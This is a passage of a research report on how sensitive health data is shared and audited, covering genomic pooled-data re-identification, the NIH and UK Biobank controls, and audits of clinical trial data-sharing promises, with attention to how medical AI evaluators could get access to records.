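Until 2008, researchers who could not publish individual people's DNA thought they could still publish averages, which seemed to reveal nothing about any one person. A genetic study of diabetes, for example, might compare 1,000 people who have the disease with 1,000 who don't. It looks at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, which are positions where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, and reports how common each version is in each group.

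*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) described a forensic method for telling whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample that mixes many people's. The method detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. It works just as well for telling whether a person's DNA was included in a table of published averages, because such a table also describes a mixture.

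The method needs the person's own DNA profile and the frequency of each version in a similar general population. Everyone has two copies of each position, so a person's share of version A is 0, 0.5 or 1. Call that share *Y*, the frequency in the general population *P* and the frequency in the study group *M*. At each position the method calculates

*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

This is positive when the study group is closer to the person than the general population is. The figures below are invented.

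| Position | Person (*Y*) | General population (*P*) | Study group (*M*) | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.312 | +0.012 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.395 | +0.005 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.197 | −0.003 |

Three positions are too few to show whether the person was in the study group, because chance shifts the group's frequencies by more than one member does. Over many positions, these chance shifts mostly cancel out, while the person's own contribution always pulls the average slightly towards them. The last step is to average *D* over all the positions and divide by its standard error. If the person wasn't in the group, the result should be near zero.

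In an idealised calculation, the statistic for a member of the group rises above zero by roughly √(*s*/*N*), where *s* is the number of independent positions and *N* is the number of people in the group. With 50,000 independent positions and 1,000 people, that is about 7, far more than chance would produce. With 100,000 people it is about 0.7, and the person is effectively hidden.

Anyone this test placed in the diabetes group would probably have diabetes. The attacker must already have the person's DNA profile, though, and using a general population of the wrong ancestry for comparison can produce false matches. Homer and colleagues showed that the attack was possible, but not that it had harmed anyone.

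In August 2008 the NIH moved the pooled results from its public web pages to the controlled access that already covered individual records, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. In November 2018 it made the pooled results of most studies openly available again, but let institutions keep the controls for sensitive cases such as small or easily stigmatised groups. It had restricted access within weeks but took ten years to reopen it. Officials may face the same lopsided blame as a hospital's data protection officer, so a data holder that restricts access after a scare may be slow to relax the restriction even if the risk turns out to be small.

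### Applying for controlled data

The NIH's main store of such records is dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which links people's DNA to their health. A senior researcher applies by describing the project and naming the collaborators, and an official with authority to sign for the researcher's institution co-signs the data use agreement. An NIH committee then checks whether the project fits what the participants consented to, but does not rank proposals by scientific merit. Some participants agreed only to research on one disease, so an evaluator who wanted to test a general medical chatbot might not be allowed to use their records. Approval lasts a year, and researchers have to report on their work to renew it.

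Committees can review access requests quickly. In *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* (2013), Erin Ramos and colleagues counted the requests to one committee, which oversaw six studies. By the end of 2011 it had approved 749 of 945 project requests (79%). The median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. The committee recorded eight breaches of the conditions of use. Most were procedural, and none exposed a participant's identity.

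Those times leave out the weeks an applicant may spend getting signatures and setting up secure computers. But they show that controlled access needn't mean long waits for a decision, at least when the committee has a single narrow question to answer. They also come with counts of all requests and known breaches, which hospital managers who judge the risk from famous scandals don't have.

By the end of 2013, 2,221 investigators had gained access to 304 studies through dbGaP and published 924 papers, according to a 2014 NIH review by Dina Paltoo and colleagues. This is good evidence of verified availability, since people can't publish results from data they never got. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the rule, because the database and the policy requiring deposits arrived almost together, leaving no earlier period for comparison.

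### Newer NIH rules and AI

Since January 2023, the NIH has required a data management and sharing plan for all research it funds that generates scientific data. Applicants can budget for preparing the data, a cost that hospital leaders often mention as an obstacle. However, researchers may limit sharing for legal, ethical or technical reasons, so a team can withhold sensitive records and still comply. The policy doesn't cover records that a hospital keeps while treating patients, unless someone uses them in an NIH-funded study.

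While the NIH was asking more researchers to share, it was making sensitive data harder to get. Since 25 January 2025, applicants have had to attest that their institution's computers meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171. COGR, an association of American research universities, calls this much stricter than the previous guidance. In April 2025 the NIH also cut off access to the data for institutions in China and several other countries that the US government considers a security threat.

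A draft NIH policy from December 2025 would go further by defining which types of data researchers may share only through controlled access. According to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*, the list includes health and financial information, facial images and individual records from clinical trials. AMIA, the medical informatics association, warned the NIH that complex, costly or slow procedures could disadvantage researchers at poorer institutions. Small independent AI evaluators would have the same difficulty.

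The rules on AI affect evaluators most directly. In March 2025 the NIH issued *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, which reminds researchers not to give controlled genomic data to unauthorised users or public AI tools. It also forbids them to share generative models trained on those data, or the models' parameters, because a model may reproduce parts of its training data. In May 2025 the NIH asked for ideas on preventing such leakage while encouraging innovation, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

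These rules make sense as privacy protection, but they also hinder safety testing. A researcher with approved access can't paste the records into a public chatbot to see how it handles them, and a hospital that has trained a generative model on the data can't simply send it to an outside laboratory for testing. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* explains that researchers may share controlled data only with people or organisations named in their access request, so an evaluator who needs the records should join the application at the start.

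### Myriad's private database

Public funders have less influence over companies. Myriad Genetics sold tests for BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Its patents kept most American competitors out until June 2013, when the US Supreme Court ruled that isolating a natural stretch of DNA does not make it patentable.

Myriad still had an advantage. Many BRCA variants are rare, and a laboratory can tell whether one is dangerous only after seeing it in enough families. Myriad had tested far more patients than anyone else and had stopped contributing to the main public database in 2004. A competitor could now read the same genes but might have to tell a patient that it didn't know what a variant meant.

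Robert Nussbaum, a geneticist in San Francisco, collected Myriad's results without going through the company. Myriad had sent a report to the doctor of every patient it tested, so Nussbaum's project asked clinics for copies with the patients' details removed. The project put the variants into ClinVar, a free NIH database launched in 2013 where laboratories publish their interpretations of genetic variants. AI evaluators could try the same approach if, for example, a benefits agency refused to release old claims. Claimants could supply their own decision letters, although volunteers would probably include too many people with a grievance.

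ClinVar grew from about 160,000 submitted interpretations in 2015 to more than a million by around 2020. By 2023 they included some from Myriad itself. Laboratories took part partly because ClinVar shows where their interpretations conflict, which helps them find mistakes, and partly because they submit judgements about variants, which are much less sensitive than patients' records.

Some laboratories also had a financial reason to submit data. The American insurer Aetna reportedly required laboratories in its BRCA testing network to submit to ClinVar. This requirement was a stronger incentive than a small prize because a laboratory that refused could lose payment for every test on Aetna's patients. It is hard to tell how much the requirement increased submissions, which were growing quickly anyway. Under a similar rule for medical AI, insurers would pay for a hospital's use of a chatbot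 only if the hospital let someone test the chatbot on local records.

### Companies that paid to look first

Some companies have paid for data that others could also use. In 1994 the drug company Merck announced that it would fund the sequencing of fragments of human genes, because it feared that rivals' broad patents would hinder its work. Waterston's laboratory put the results in a public database within 48 hours, and had released about 163,000 sequences by August 1995, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*. Merck got no special access, but it benefited because the fragments were harder to patent once they were public.

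The drug companies that helped fund sequencing at UK Biobank wanted early access to the data. UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. Sequencing all their genomes cost about £200 million. Four companies paid half, and the Wellcome Trust and the British government paid the rest. Clinical Services Journal's *UK Biobank sequences whole genomes of 200,000 participants* names the companies as Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson. In return, they could use the data for nine months before other approved researchers. UK Biobank released the first 200,000 genomes to those researchers in November 2021 and the full set two years later.

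Other scientists lost nine months but gained a dataset that might not otherwise have existed. That bargain would be bad for a safety test, because an AI developer with early access could train on the cases. A developer could still help pay for a test set if it agreed not to see the contents.

### The UK Biobank leak

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, approved teams downloaded de-identified data to their own computers and promised to delete the data when they finished. UK Biobank introduced an online platform in 2020, and from 2024 nearly all researchers had to work on it. They could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

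On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. The oversight committee's report (2026) describes more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis or results that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual participants' data. One of the three covered all 500,000 participants, and a postgraduate had exported that data using a registered colleague's login. In another case, a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

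The records did not include names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought them. But the committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on accounts from the institutions involved and had little chance to verify them. medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* calls the investigation "neither comprehensive nor forensic".

UK Biobank banned the institutions and, at the government's request, shut the platform to everyone, including researchers who had followed every rule. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a gradual reopening from September, with no downloads at first and access only for institutions that had completed their training, reports and deletions. In mid-September users were still asking when they could get back in. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that by 22 October the platform had passed an outside firm's security check, but UK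 Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control NHS data. In December the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a briefing on the staged reopening.

The case supports Inoue's (2026) argument in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight should continue after applicants have been checked and given access. UK Biobank had approved the projects and signed contracts with the institutions, but this didn't stop someone from borrowing a password. It now plans to inspect every file that leaves the platform, by hand at first and automatically from early 2027. An AI evaluator would probably need to export much less than a geneticist does, perhaps only a table of scores, which would make those checks easier.

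The leak also complicated the most promising change to liability in British health data. UK Biobank's volunteers had consented to the use of their medical records, but for years UK Biobank could not get most of their GP records in England. Naomi Allen, its chief scientist, explained in The Times' *Watershed moment as doctors' records linked to UK Biobank* that GPs had to accept legal liability for each patient's data, which made sharing unworkable in practice. On 10 February 2026, a government notice moved the responsibility and liability to NHS England. UK Biobank (2026) expected the records to double the number of known cases of some conditions.

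The notice removed the GPs' main reason for refusing, but researchers did not get the records immediately. UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed in 2025 to keep GP data off the platform until there were checks on what users took out. Those checks were still not in place when the listings appeared on Xianyu two months after the notice.

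## Audits of promised and delivered clinical trial data

UK Biobank's researchers did not receive GP records as soon as sharing was permitted, and promises to share clinical trial data often go unfulfilled too. Trials are a good place to measure how often this happens, because several research teams have asked the people who made these promises for the data.

### Registration, results and patients' records

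A clinical trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, may announce the trial, publish its overall results, or let outsiders analyse the patients' records. A sponsor may do one of these without doing the others.

| | What outsiders can see | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | That the trial exists and what it will measure | Medical journals' rule of 2005; US law of 2007 |
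| Summary results | Totals and averages, such as the number of heart attacks in each group | US law of 2007; first stage of the European Medicines Agency's Policy 0070 |
| Individual participant data | A record for each patient, usually de-identified | Medical journals' rule of 2018; planned second stage of Policy 0070 |

An AI evaluator would need individual participant data, because summary results can't show what a model would have advised for a particular patient or whether that patient then got worse.

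The rules are weakest for the data an evaluator would need most. Since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors from leading journals, has made registration a condition of publishing a trial. An editor can check this quickly, and an author who forgot to register at the start can't fix the omission later.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on a federal website and report summary results there, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The Act set fines of up to $10,000 a day. Many sponsors still ignored the reporting requirement, and federal officials did little to enforce it, according to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*.

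The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new medicines for the European Union, relies less on sponsors to share data. Under a policy that took effect in 2015, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. A second stage would release individual participant data. According to *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022), this stage had no date as of 2022, and the agency had halted further development after Brexit forced it to move to the Netherlands.

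In January 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) proposed requiring authors to release de-identified participant data within six months of publishing a trial, arguing that patients had put themselves at risk to produce the data. Many people objected that this was impractical, expensive, or a threat to patients' privacy and researchers' interests. In 2017 the editors announced a weaker rule in *Data Sharing Statements for Clinical Trials*, explaining that the mechanisms for a universal mandate were not in place. Papers submitted since July 2018 must include a statement on whether the data will be shared, and trials that began enrolling patients from 2019 must include a sharing plan in their registration.

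Authors can comply with the 2018 rule by stating that they will not share their data. Florian Naudet, a French researcher who has led or joined several of the audits below, and his co-authors called the policy inadequate in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*. They wanted the editors to make sharing compulsory, enforce the rule at every affiliated journal and measure whether authors actually shared their data.

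### Promises rise, delivery doesn't

The broadest evidence comes from *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 105 studies covering 2,121,580 articles in medicine and health. It estimated that 8% of articles from 2016 to 2021 declared that their data were public (95% confidence interval 5% to 11%), but only 2% had data that checkers could verify as public (1% to 3%).

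Declarations also became more common, rising from an estimated 4% of articles in 2014 to 9% in 2020. Verified availability did not clearly rise, though the analysis could not exclude a small increase. Tracking only declarations would therefore have overstated how quickly medical research was opening up.

The 2% figure measures open data, and most patient records are too sensitive to share openly. Hamilton and colleagues counted data as public only if they were immediately available, so a trial that releases records to approved applicants would not normally qualify. Only eight of the 105 underlying studies were at low risk of bias.

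Journal policy seemed to matter, but the estimates are very imprecise.

| Journal's policy on sharing data | Declared public | Verified public (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 65% | 33% (5–69%) |
| Encouraged | 17% | 8% (0–48%) |
| No policy | 17% | 4% (0–95%) |

Each verified figure rests on only two or three studies. As in genomics, authors who were willing to share data may also have chosen the stricter journals. Still, requiring sharing probably increases it more than encouraging it does, though even with a requirement, most of the data seems not to be public. None of the 105 studies examined whether researchers followed funder or university policies, so they provide little evidence about duties that a hospital's own managers would notice.

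Sharing rates varied widely by type of data. Checkers found public data for 57% of articles with genetic sequences, which have established repositories and accession numbers, but for only about 1% of articles with trial data. Researchers who studied people were 56% less likely to share data than those who didn't.

Researchers who study data sharing don't always share their own data. Hamilton and colleagues wanted the article-by-article data behind earlier studies of data sharing, but for 44 teams it was missing or incomplete online. They asked for it and got what they needed for 20 of the 44.

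### Emailing the authors

Many papers promise data on request, including 56% of those in the BMJ Open badge trial. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues tested such promises in the first half of 2021 and published the results in 2022. They found 1,792 papers, published in BioMed Central's journals in January 2019, whose authors offered data on request, some with conditions. They emailed every author and sent one reminder. Only 123 authors (6.9%) supplied data, and most of the others never answered.

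Of the 22 authors who wanted a confidentiality or data transfer agreement, only eight eventually sent data, and ten stopped replying after they received the agreement. One author asked what the advantage of sharing would be.

The request was easy to ignore because Gabelica's team did not plan to use the data and only wanted to see whether authors would send them. A researcher with a specific question might obtain data more often. The papers also covered all kinds of medical research, and only 11 of the 123 datasets came from randomised trials. Still, the result makes "available on request" nearly worthless as evidence that data are available. At that rate, an evaluator who needed ten datasets would have to write to about 145 authors.

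Offers to share data on request are still common. *Data-sharing practices in publications funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research* examined 361 articles supported by Canada's main public funder of health research and published between January 2020 and June 2023. About 13% offered data on request and another 14% on "reasonable request".

Authors responded much better when a journal had made sharing a condition of publication. *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018) followed up 37 trials in The BMJ and PLOS Medicine, all submitted after the journals had adopted firm sharing requirements. The team wrote from a Stanford address, sent up to three reminders, and counted a dataset only if it was complete and clear enough to rerun the main analysis.

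The auditors got usable data for 17 of the 37 trials (46%, with an interval of 30% to 62%). They had expected more than 80% if the policies worked. When data did arrive, the median wait was four days.

The team got no usable data from the other 20 trials, for several reasons. It could open the datasets from two trials but not interpret them. One research group, responsible for two more, asked for £607 to prepare the files, which the team declined to pay because others had shared for free. Another group was still discussing terms after seven months. Nine sets of authors never replied or went quiet after agreeing, six refused, and none of them mentioned privacy.

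Three of the 19 datasets received contained patients' dates of birth, and one of those also gave their country and postcode. Perhaps the researchers who sent them should have thought more carefully before sharing. A rule that pushes busy researchers to email files to strangers can make data available and breach patients' privacy at the same time.

### Checking the editors' weaker rule

The 2018 requirement for a data-sharing statement led many trial authors to promise data. *Evaluation of Data Sharing After Implementation* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trial reports published in JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine between July 2018 and April 2020. In 334 of them (69%), the authors declared that they would share data. In most of the other 153, they gave no reason for withholding it.

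Danchev and colleagues then looked for the data and found two datasets, both from the same trial, openly available on a journal's website. Another 89 articles named a repository where researchers could apply for the data, but the repositories had the data for only 17 (19%).

That 19% probably understates how often promises to share data were kept. About half of the 72 missing datasets were under embargo or awaiting a regulator's approval of the product, and the check took place less than two years after the first of these papers came out, so some data may have arrived later. But the team did not apply for the 17 datasets it found, so it didn't establish that an applicant would get them.

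Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, compared 65 trials from before the editors' data-sharing policy with 65 from after it, all in the ten leading surgical journals that publish trials. They obtained data for two trials in each group. With samples this small, a modest improvement in sharing could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would have shown.

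In 2013, the American and European drug industry associations committed to sharing trial data responsibly while protecting patients' privacy and companies' incentives to invest. To test this commitment, Siebert and colleagues asked the sponsors of 62 randomly chosen trials for their data. European regulators had relied on these trials to approve new medicines between 2017 and 2019. The researchers received data for ten trials (16%) after a median wait of 253 days, though their own university's legal review caused part of the delay.

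Having a sharing policy made little visible difference. Of the 52 trials whose data never arrived, 40 belonged to companies with one. The most common explanation, given for 13 trials, was that a follow-up study was still running. Confidentiality was the explanation for nine trials and privacy for one.

Privacy comes up far less in these audits than in the interviews by Youssef and colleagues, where hospital leaders called it their main worry. Trial sponsors may worry less because they often plan for de-identification, and some privacy concerns may go unrecorded because people who never reply give no reason. But the difference is also a reason not to assume that better privacy technology would have released most of these datasets. Many authors seem to have lacked either the time to share their data or a reason to make time for it.

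### From application to analysis

Siebert and colleagues had much more success with trials that sponsors had already listed on a sharing platform. In a parallel project, described in *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*, they requested data from 62 trials drawn at random from the three main platforms. By May 2022 they had agreement for 90% of the trials, far above the 16% noted earlier, though agreement does not guarantee that the data will be delivered.

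The oldest of the three is ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), which has taken requests since May 2013 and serves mostly drug companies. The Yale University Open Data Access Project (YODA), also founded in 2013, handles requests for trials by Johnson & Johnson and others. Vivli, a non-profit that grew out of a project at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, launched in 2016 and now lists the most trials. They all follow roughly the same steps:

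1. A researcher finds a trial in the public catalogue and submits a proposal that sets out the question and how the team will analyse the data.
2. Staff check that the proposal is complete, and the sponsor checks that it can supply what the researcher wants.
3. Reviewers judge whether the science is sound. CSDR uses an independent panel and YODA's academics decide for the companies, but on Vivli each contributor sets its own requirements, and some companies make the decision themselves.
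4. The researcher's institution signs a data use agreement. Vivli negotiated its agreement with the contributors beforehand and won't change it for applicants, which saves months of argument between lawyers.
5. The sponsor de-identifies the records and the researcher analyses them in a secure research environment. Some sponsors allow downloads.

The latest public counts come from different dates, and adding them up could count some trials twice because companies such as Roche, Lilly and UCB have used more than one platform.

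| Platform | Date of count | Studies listed | Requests | Approved | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivli | October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |
| CSDR | April 2024 | 3,072 | 757 | 484 | 129 |
| YODA | January 2025 | over 500 (January 2026) | not given | 431 | 157 |

The figures are from Vivli and from CSDR's *Metrics*. Those for YODA are from Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) and YSPH DSDE's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. As with the NIH's dbGaP database, the publications are the best evidence of verified availability.

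Use of shared trial data grew slowly at first. An early study by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, reported by Applied Clinical Trials, counted 3,255 trials on CSDR, YODA and a third scheme, but only 234 proposals to use them. By October 2026, Vivli alone had received almost ten times as many proposals.

Refusals have become somewhat more common on Vivli. By November 2022, it had approved 342 requests and denied 62, according to Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022). That is an approval rate of 85% among decided requests. Subtracting those totals from the October 2026 figures gives 712 approvals and 219 denials since then, an approval rate of 76%. Some denials have mundane reasons, such as a request for measurements that the trial never took.

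Researchers had also withdrawn 865 requests, more than three times the number that Vivli's contributors had denied. A researcher may withdraw because funding fell through, or because a sponsor's questions made it obvious that the sponsor would deny the request. The counts don't distinguish the two, so the denial rate may understate how often sponsors turn researchers away.

CSDR's published figures show that 211 of the 757 proposals had lapsed before anyone signed an agreement because the researcher withdrew or stopped responding. Reviewers or staff had also turned down 117, including some they invited researchers to resubmit. Only two failed because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk.

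These data-sharing platforms are slow. For proposals from 2021, CSDR's initial and sponsor checks took two months on average, the independent panel's review one month, and the data use agreement 1.4 months. The full process took 5.5 months on average, though that figure comes from only four proposals. Vivli's *How to Guides* tell applicants to expect a few months. A six-month wait is tolerable for a study of an old drug, but an AI model might have been replaced by then. An evaluator would therefore do better to get approval for a test procedure that works on any model than for a test of one version.

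Trial platforms are also poorly suited to AI evaluation in other ways. Trial records are mostly structured measurements from carefully selected patients, without the messy notes that make hospital charts hard for models. Vivli lets researchers export only traditional machine-learning models, after strict anonymisation checks. An evaluator would instead want to bring a model in and take out only scores. That could work for a model that runs inside the secure environment, but most commercial chatbots run on their developers' servers, so testing one would mean sending patients' records outside.

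### Why companies built the catalogues

According to Danchev and colleagues, the data repository of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which holds publicly funded trials, contained only 100 studies in May 2016. Drug companies had already listed thousands elsewhere. This seems odd at first, because companies have more commercial secrets to protect and academics talk more about openness. Among the trials Danchev's team examined, 89% of those funded by the NIH promised to share data, compared with 61% of those funded by industry.

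Public pressure partly explains the difference between companies and universities. Companies faced years of criticism for hiding unfavourable results. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included promoting the antidepressant paroxetine for children and withholding safety data about a diabetes drug. CSDR began taking requests in 2013, with GSK as a leading participant. The European Medicines Agency had started releasing documents on request in 2010 and was preparing Policy 0070, so companies could also expect regulators to act if they didn't. Nobody has isolated the effect of these pressures, but a university that ran one unremarkable trial had much less to fear from newspapers or regulators.

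The 2013 pledge can't have been enough by itself. Siebert and colleagues cite an audit that found data available for 9 of 61 industry trials published in leading journals in the second half of 2015.

Sharing a trial also costs companies less than it costs academic groups. A company with hundreds of trials can reuse one policy and one trained team. Alnylam, a drug company that belongs to Vivli, has a director of clinical trial disclosure and transparency, and Johnson & Johnson employs someone to coordinate its work with YODA. An academic group may have a single trial, a grant that has run out and a statistician who has moved to another job. In 2021 Vivli charged academics $4,000 to host a study for the long term, or $9,500 if they wanted an independent panel to review requests. Those fees would be trivial for Pfizer but can be hard for a group with no money left to pay. The NIH's 2023 policy,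 which lets applicants budget for such costs, should help with future trials.

Career incentives may also discourage researchers from sharing data. Danchev and colleagues point out that researchers advance by publishing in prominent journals, often using data that nobody else has. A drug company, by contrast, makes its money from the drug, and once regulators have approved it, the trial data may be of little use to a rival. Consistent with this, almost a third of the industry-funded trials that promised data would release them only after product approval, a condition that hardly any other trials imposed.

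Companies also choose which trials to list on the platforms, and their choices differ greatly. By September 2022, researchers had used CSDR to ask 12 companies about 1,791 trials that were not in the catalogue, and the companies had agreed to 726 (41%). GSK agreed to 216 of 303, but Astellas agreed to only 10 of 99. Some refusals may have had good reasons, such as old consent forms. Still, the catalogue's 8,711 studies are those that sponsors were willing to show, which is why the 90% and 16% results are compatible.

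Most of the trials in the BMJ and PLOS Medicine audit had no industry funding, and the researchers who ran them delivered usable data more often and far faster than the drug companies behind the European approvals. Companies are therefore not simply more open than academics. The academics had to meet a journal's requirement, while the companies had only their own policies. Companies did better at building a system that works year after year for requesters they do not know, and hospitals asked to support AI testing would need something similar.

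### The fear of a hostile reanalysis

Sponsors worry that someone will use their data to attack them, such as a competitor, a lawyer looking for clients, or an academic who already believes that the drug is dangerous. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97% of trial researchers would share data for a meta-analysis, which combines many trials, but only 73% would share it for a reanalysis of their own trial.

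The worry is statistically sound. If an analyst tests a harmless drug for 20 unrelated side effects, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An analyst who reports only the alarming result can make a safe drug look dangerous without falsifying any data.

Agreed protocols are a good way to limit false alarms. If the analyst has to name one side effect in advance, the risk of a false alarm falls back to 5%, and anyone can compare the published paper with the plan. Joseph Ross, who co-directs YODA, told Clinical Leader that applicants must set out their plans beforehand so that journal reviewers can check whether they followed them. YODA also requires researchers to report their results. It tightened this rule because many early users treated their analyses as side projects and never finished them.

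Reanalyses so far have mostly confirmed the published results, which should reassure sponsors. Naudet and colleagues fully reproduced 14 of the 17 trials they could reanalyse. Two others contained errors that left the conclusions unchanged, and one paper didn't describe its methods well enough to check. Siebert's team reproduced the conclusions of all ten trials it reanalysed. These samples may overstate how reproducible trials are, because sponsors who are confident of their results have less reason to refuse to share data, as Grossman's theory of disclosure would predict.

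Reanalysis is also rare. Siebert and colleagues found 88 publications based on data from the platforms, and only three were reanalyses of a published trial. One agreed with the original and another suggested that it had overestimated the benefit. The third, a 2015 reanalysis of GSK's paroxetine trial in adolescents, contradicted the original paper, finding no convincing benefit and more harm, including suicidal behaviour. It showed that sharing data can benefit patients even when the findings are damaging to the company that shares it.

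A protocol can protect a sponsor from false accusations but not from true ones, nor should it. A sponsor that fears an accurate audit can still refuse by citing a vague standard of "scientific merit". Siebert's team had arranged for a journal to peer-review its plan before it requested any data. Pfizer still turned the project down through Vivli for insufficient scientific merit, while YODA's reviewers approved it.

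An AI evaluator could offer a hospital a similar bargain by fixing the cases, the scoring rule and the definition of a dangerous error in advance, and agreeing not to search the records for anything else. That should reassure a hospital that fears an open-ended search. But if the hospital could still reject the plan on its merits, the evaluator would want someone outside the hospital to judge them.

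## Social science journals, secure data centres and platform data

### A compulsory rule at one psychology journal

The audit of trials in The BMJ and PLOS Medicine couldn't show how much difference those journals' sharing rules had made, because it had no earlier papers to compare. The psychology journal Cognition allows a before-and-after comparison, because on 1 March 2015 it began requiring authors to make their data public before an article appeared.

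Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, examined all 591 empirical articles that the journal *Cognition* published between March 2014 and March 2017. They counted data as reusable if a checker could open the files and found the data complete and understandable after a brief look.

| | Submitted before the rule | Submitted after the rule |
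|---|---|---|
| Articles | 417 | 174 |
| Declared that data were available | 104 (25%) | 136 (78%) |
| Had reusable data | 23 (6%) | 85 (49%) |

Articles declared available data more often and more of them had reusable data, whereas in medicine only declarations clearly increased. Still, 89 of the 174 articles under the rule were published without reusable data. The editors knew of no author who had asked for an exemption, so they probably did not enforce the rule consistently. Some files labelled as supplementary data contained research materials instead.

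Data sharing at Cognition was already increasing before the journal's 2015 data-sharing rule. To allow for this, Hardwicke and colleagues fitted one trend to articles submitted before the rule and another to those submitted after, then measured the jump between the two. An article submitted just after the rule was about 1.5 times as likely to declare available data as one submitted just before (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.9), and the upward trend then steepened. By the end of the period, nearly every article declared available data, and about three quarters of the data were reusable.

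A new editor-in-chief arrived at the same time as the rule, which makes it harder to credit the rule alone. Authors who disliked sharing data may also have gone to other journals. Hardwicke and colleagues found no sign that authors left in large numbers, since regular authors kept publishing there and the journal's output grew. But regular authors are the least likely to leave, and newcomers who liked the rule could have replaced others who didn't. An AI funder that made testing a condition of its grants would face the same problem, because it might record excellent compliance among the hospitals that stayed while the most reluctant ones stopped applying.

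Requiring data sharing still looks more effective than rewarding it. After Psychological Science introduced badges, 14% of its articles had complete data, while 49% of articles at Cognition had reusable data, although the journals and the checks differed. Neither result shows how long the improvement lasts. Neve and Rousselet point out in *The Evolution of Data Sharing Practices in the Psychological Literature* that the original studies followed the two journals for at most 25 months. Hardwicke (2024) found only a moderate increase in research transparency across psychology between 2017 and 2022.

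Access to the data also did not guarantee that results could be reproduced. Hardwicke and colleagues tried to repeat selected analyses from 35 articles with reusable data. They matched every number in 11 articles unaided and in another 11 with the authors' help. In the remaining 13, at least one number was still off by 10% or more, or they lacked the information to recalculate it, though this seldom seemed to threaten the article's conclusions. The most common problem was an unclear description of the analysis. An evaluator may therefore be unable to use a hospital's records if the hospital stops answering questions after handing them over, so a contract should pay for some staff time after delivery.

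### Checking research on confidential data

Many economists work with tax records, company accounts and other data they have no right to publish. The American Economic Association (2017), which publishes several of the field's leading journals, said in a job notice that many papers used proprietary data and were exempt from its rule on posting data. It wanted to track those datasets systematically.

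The American Economic Association now has a data editor, Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University, whose staff check papers before publication. Under the association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, these checks include trying to reproduce the results. There was good reason to start checking, since Chang and Li had earlier reproduced the key findings of only 22 of the 59 published economics papers whose data they had, according to Hardwicke and colleagues.

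Authors can now send confidential data privately to the data editor if their agreement with the data holder allows it. The editor's staff run the author's code without publishing the data. According to the AEA Data Editor, this generally needs no separate ethics approval, because a reproducibility check doesn't count as taking part in the research. Some data holders still want an ethics board to review the request, and Cornell's board has agreed to do so.

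Sometimes the data can't leave the building where the author analysed them. The association's third-party verification procedure lets someone else, such as a researcher who already has permission to use the same data, run the code and report back. In rare cases, the editors can relax a requirement that authors can't meet for reasons beyond their control. The editors must then note the change in the published article, and the authors must still tell the data editor where the data came from.

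The American Economic Association's *AEA Data and Code Policies and Guidance* adds that authors may not have exclusive access to their data. Other researchers must have some way to obtain the data, even if it requires a long application. An equivalent rule for AI testing would stop a developer from advertising a test on a hospital's records if the hospital refused access to everyone else.

This is a good model for a confidential safety evaluation because a trusted inspector sees the records, the public sees the results, and the editors disclose any exceptions. It has two weaknesses. The pressure falls on the author, who needs the publication, while the company that owns the data may not care whether the paper appears. And the inspector can confirm that the code turns the data into the published numbers, but not that the company supplied the right data.

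### How government agencies let researchers in

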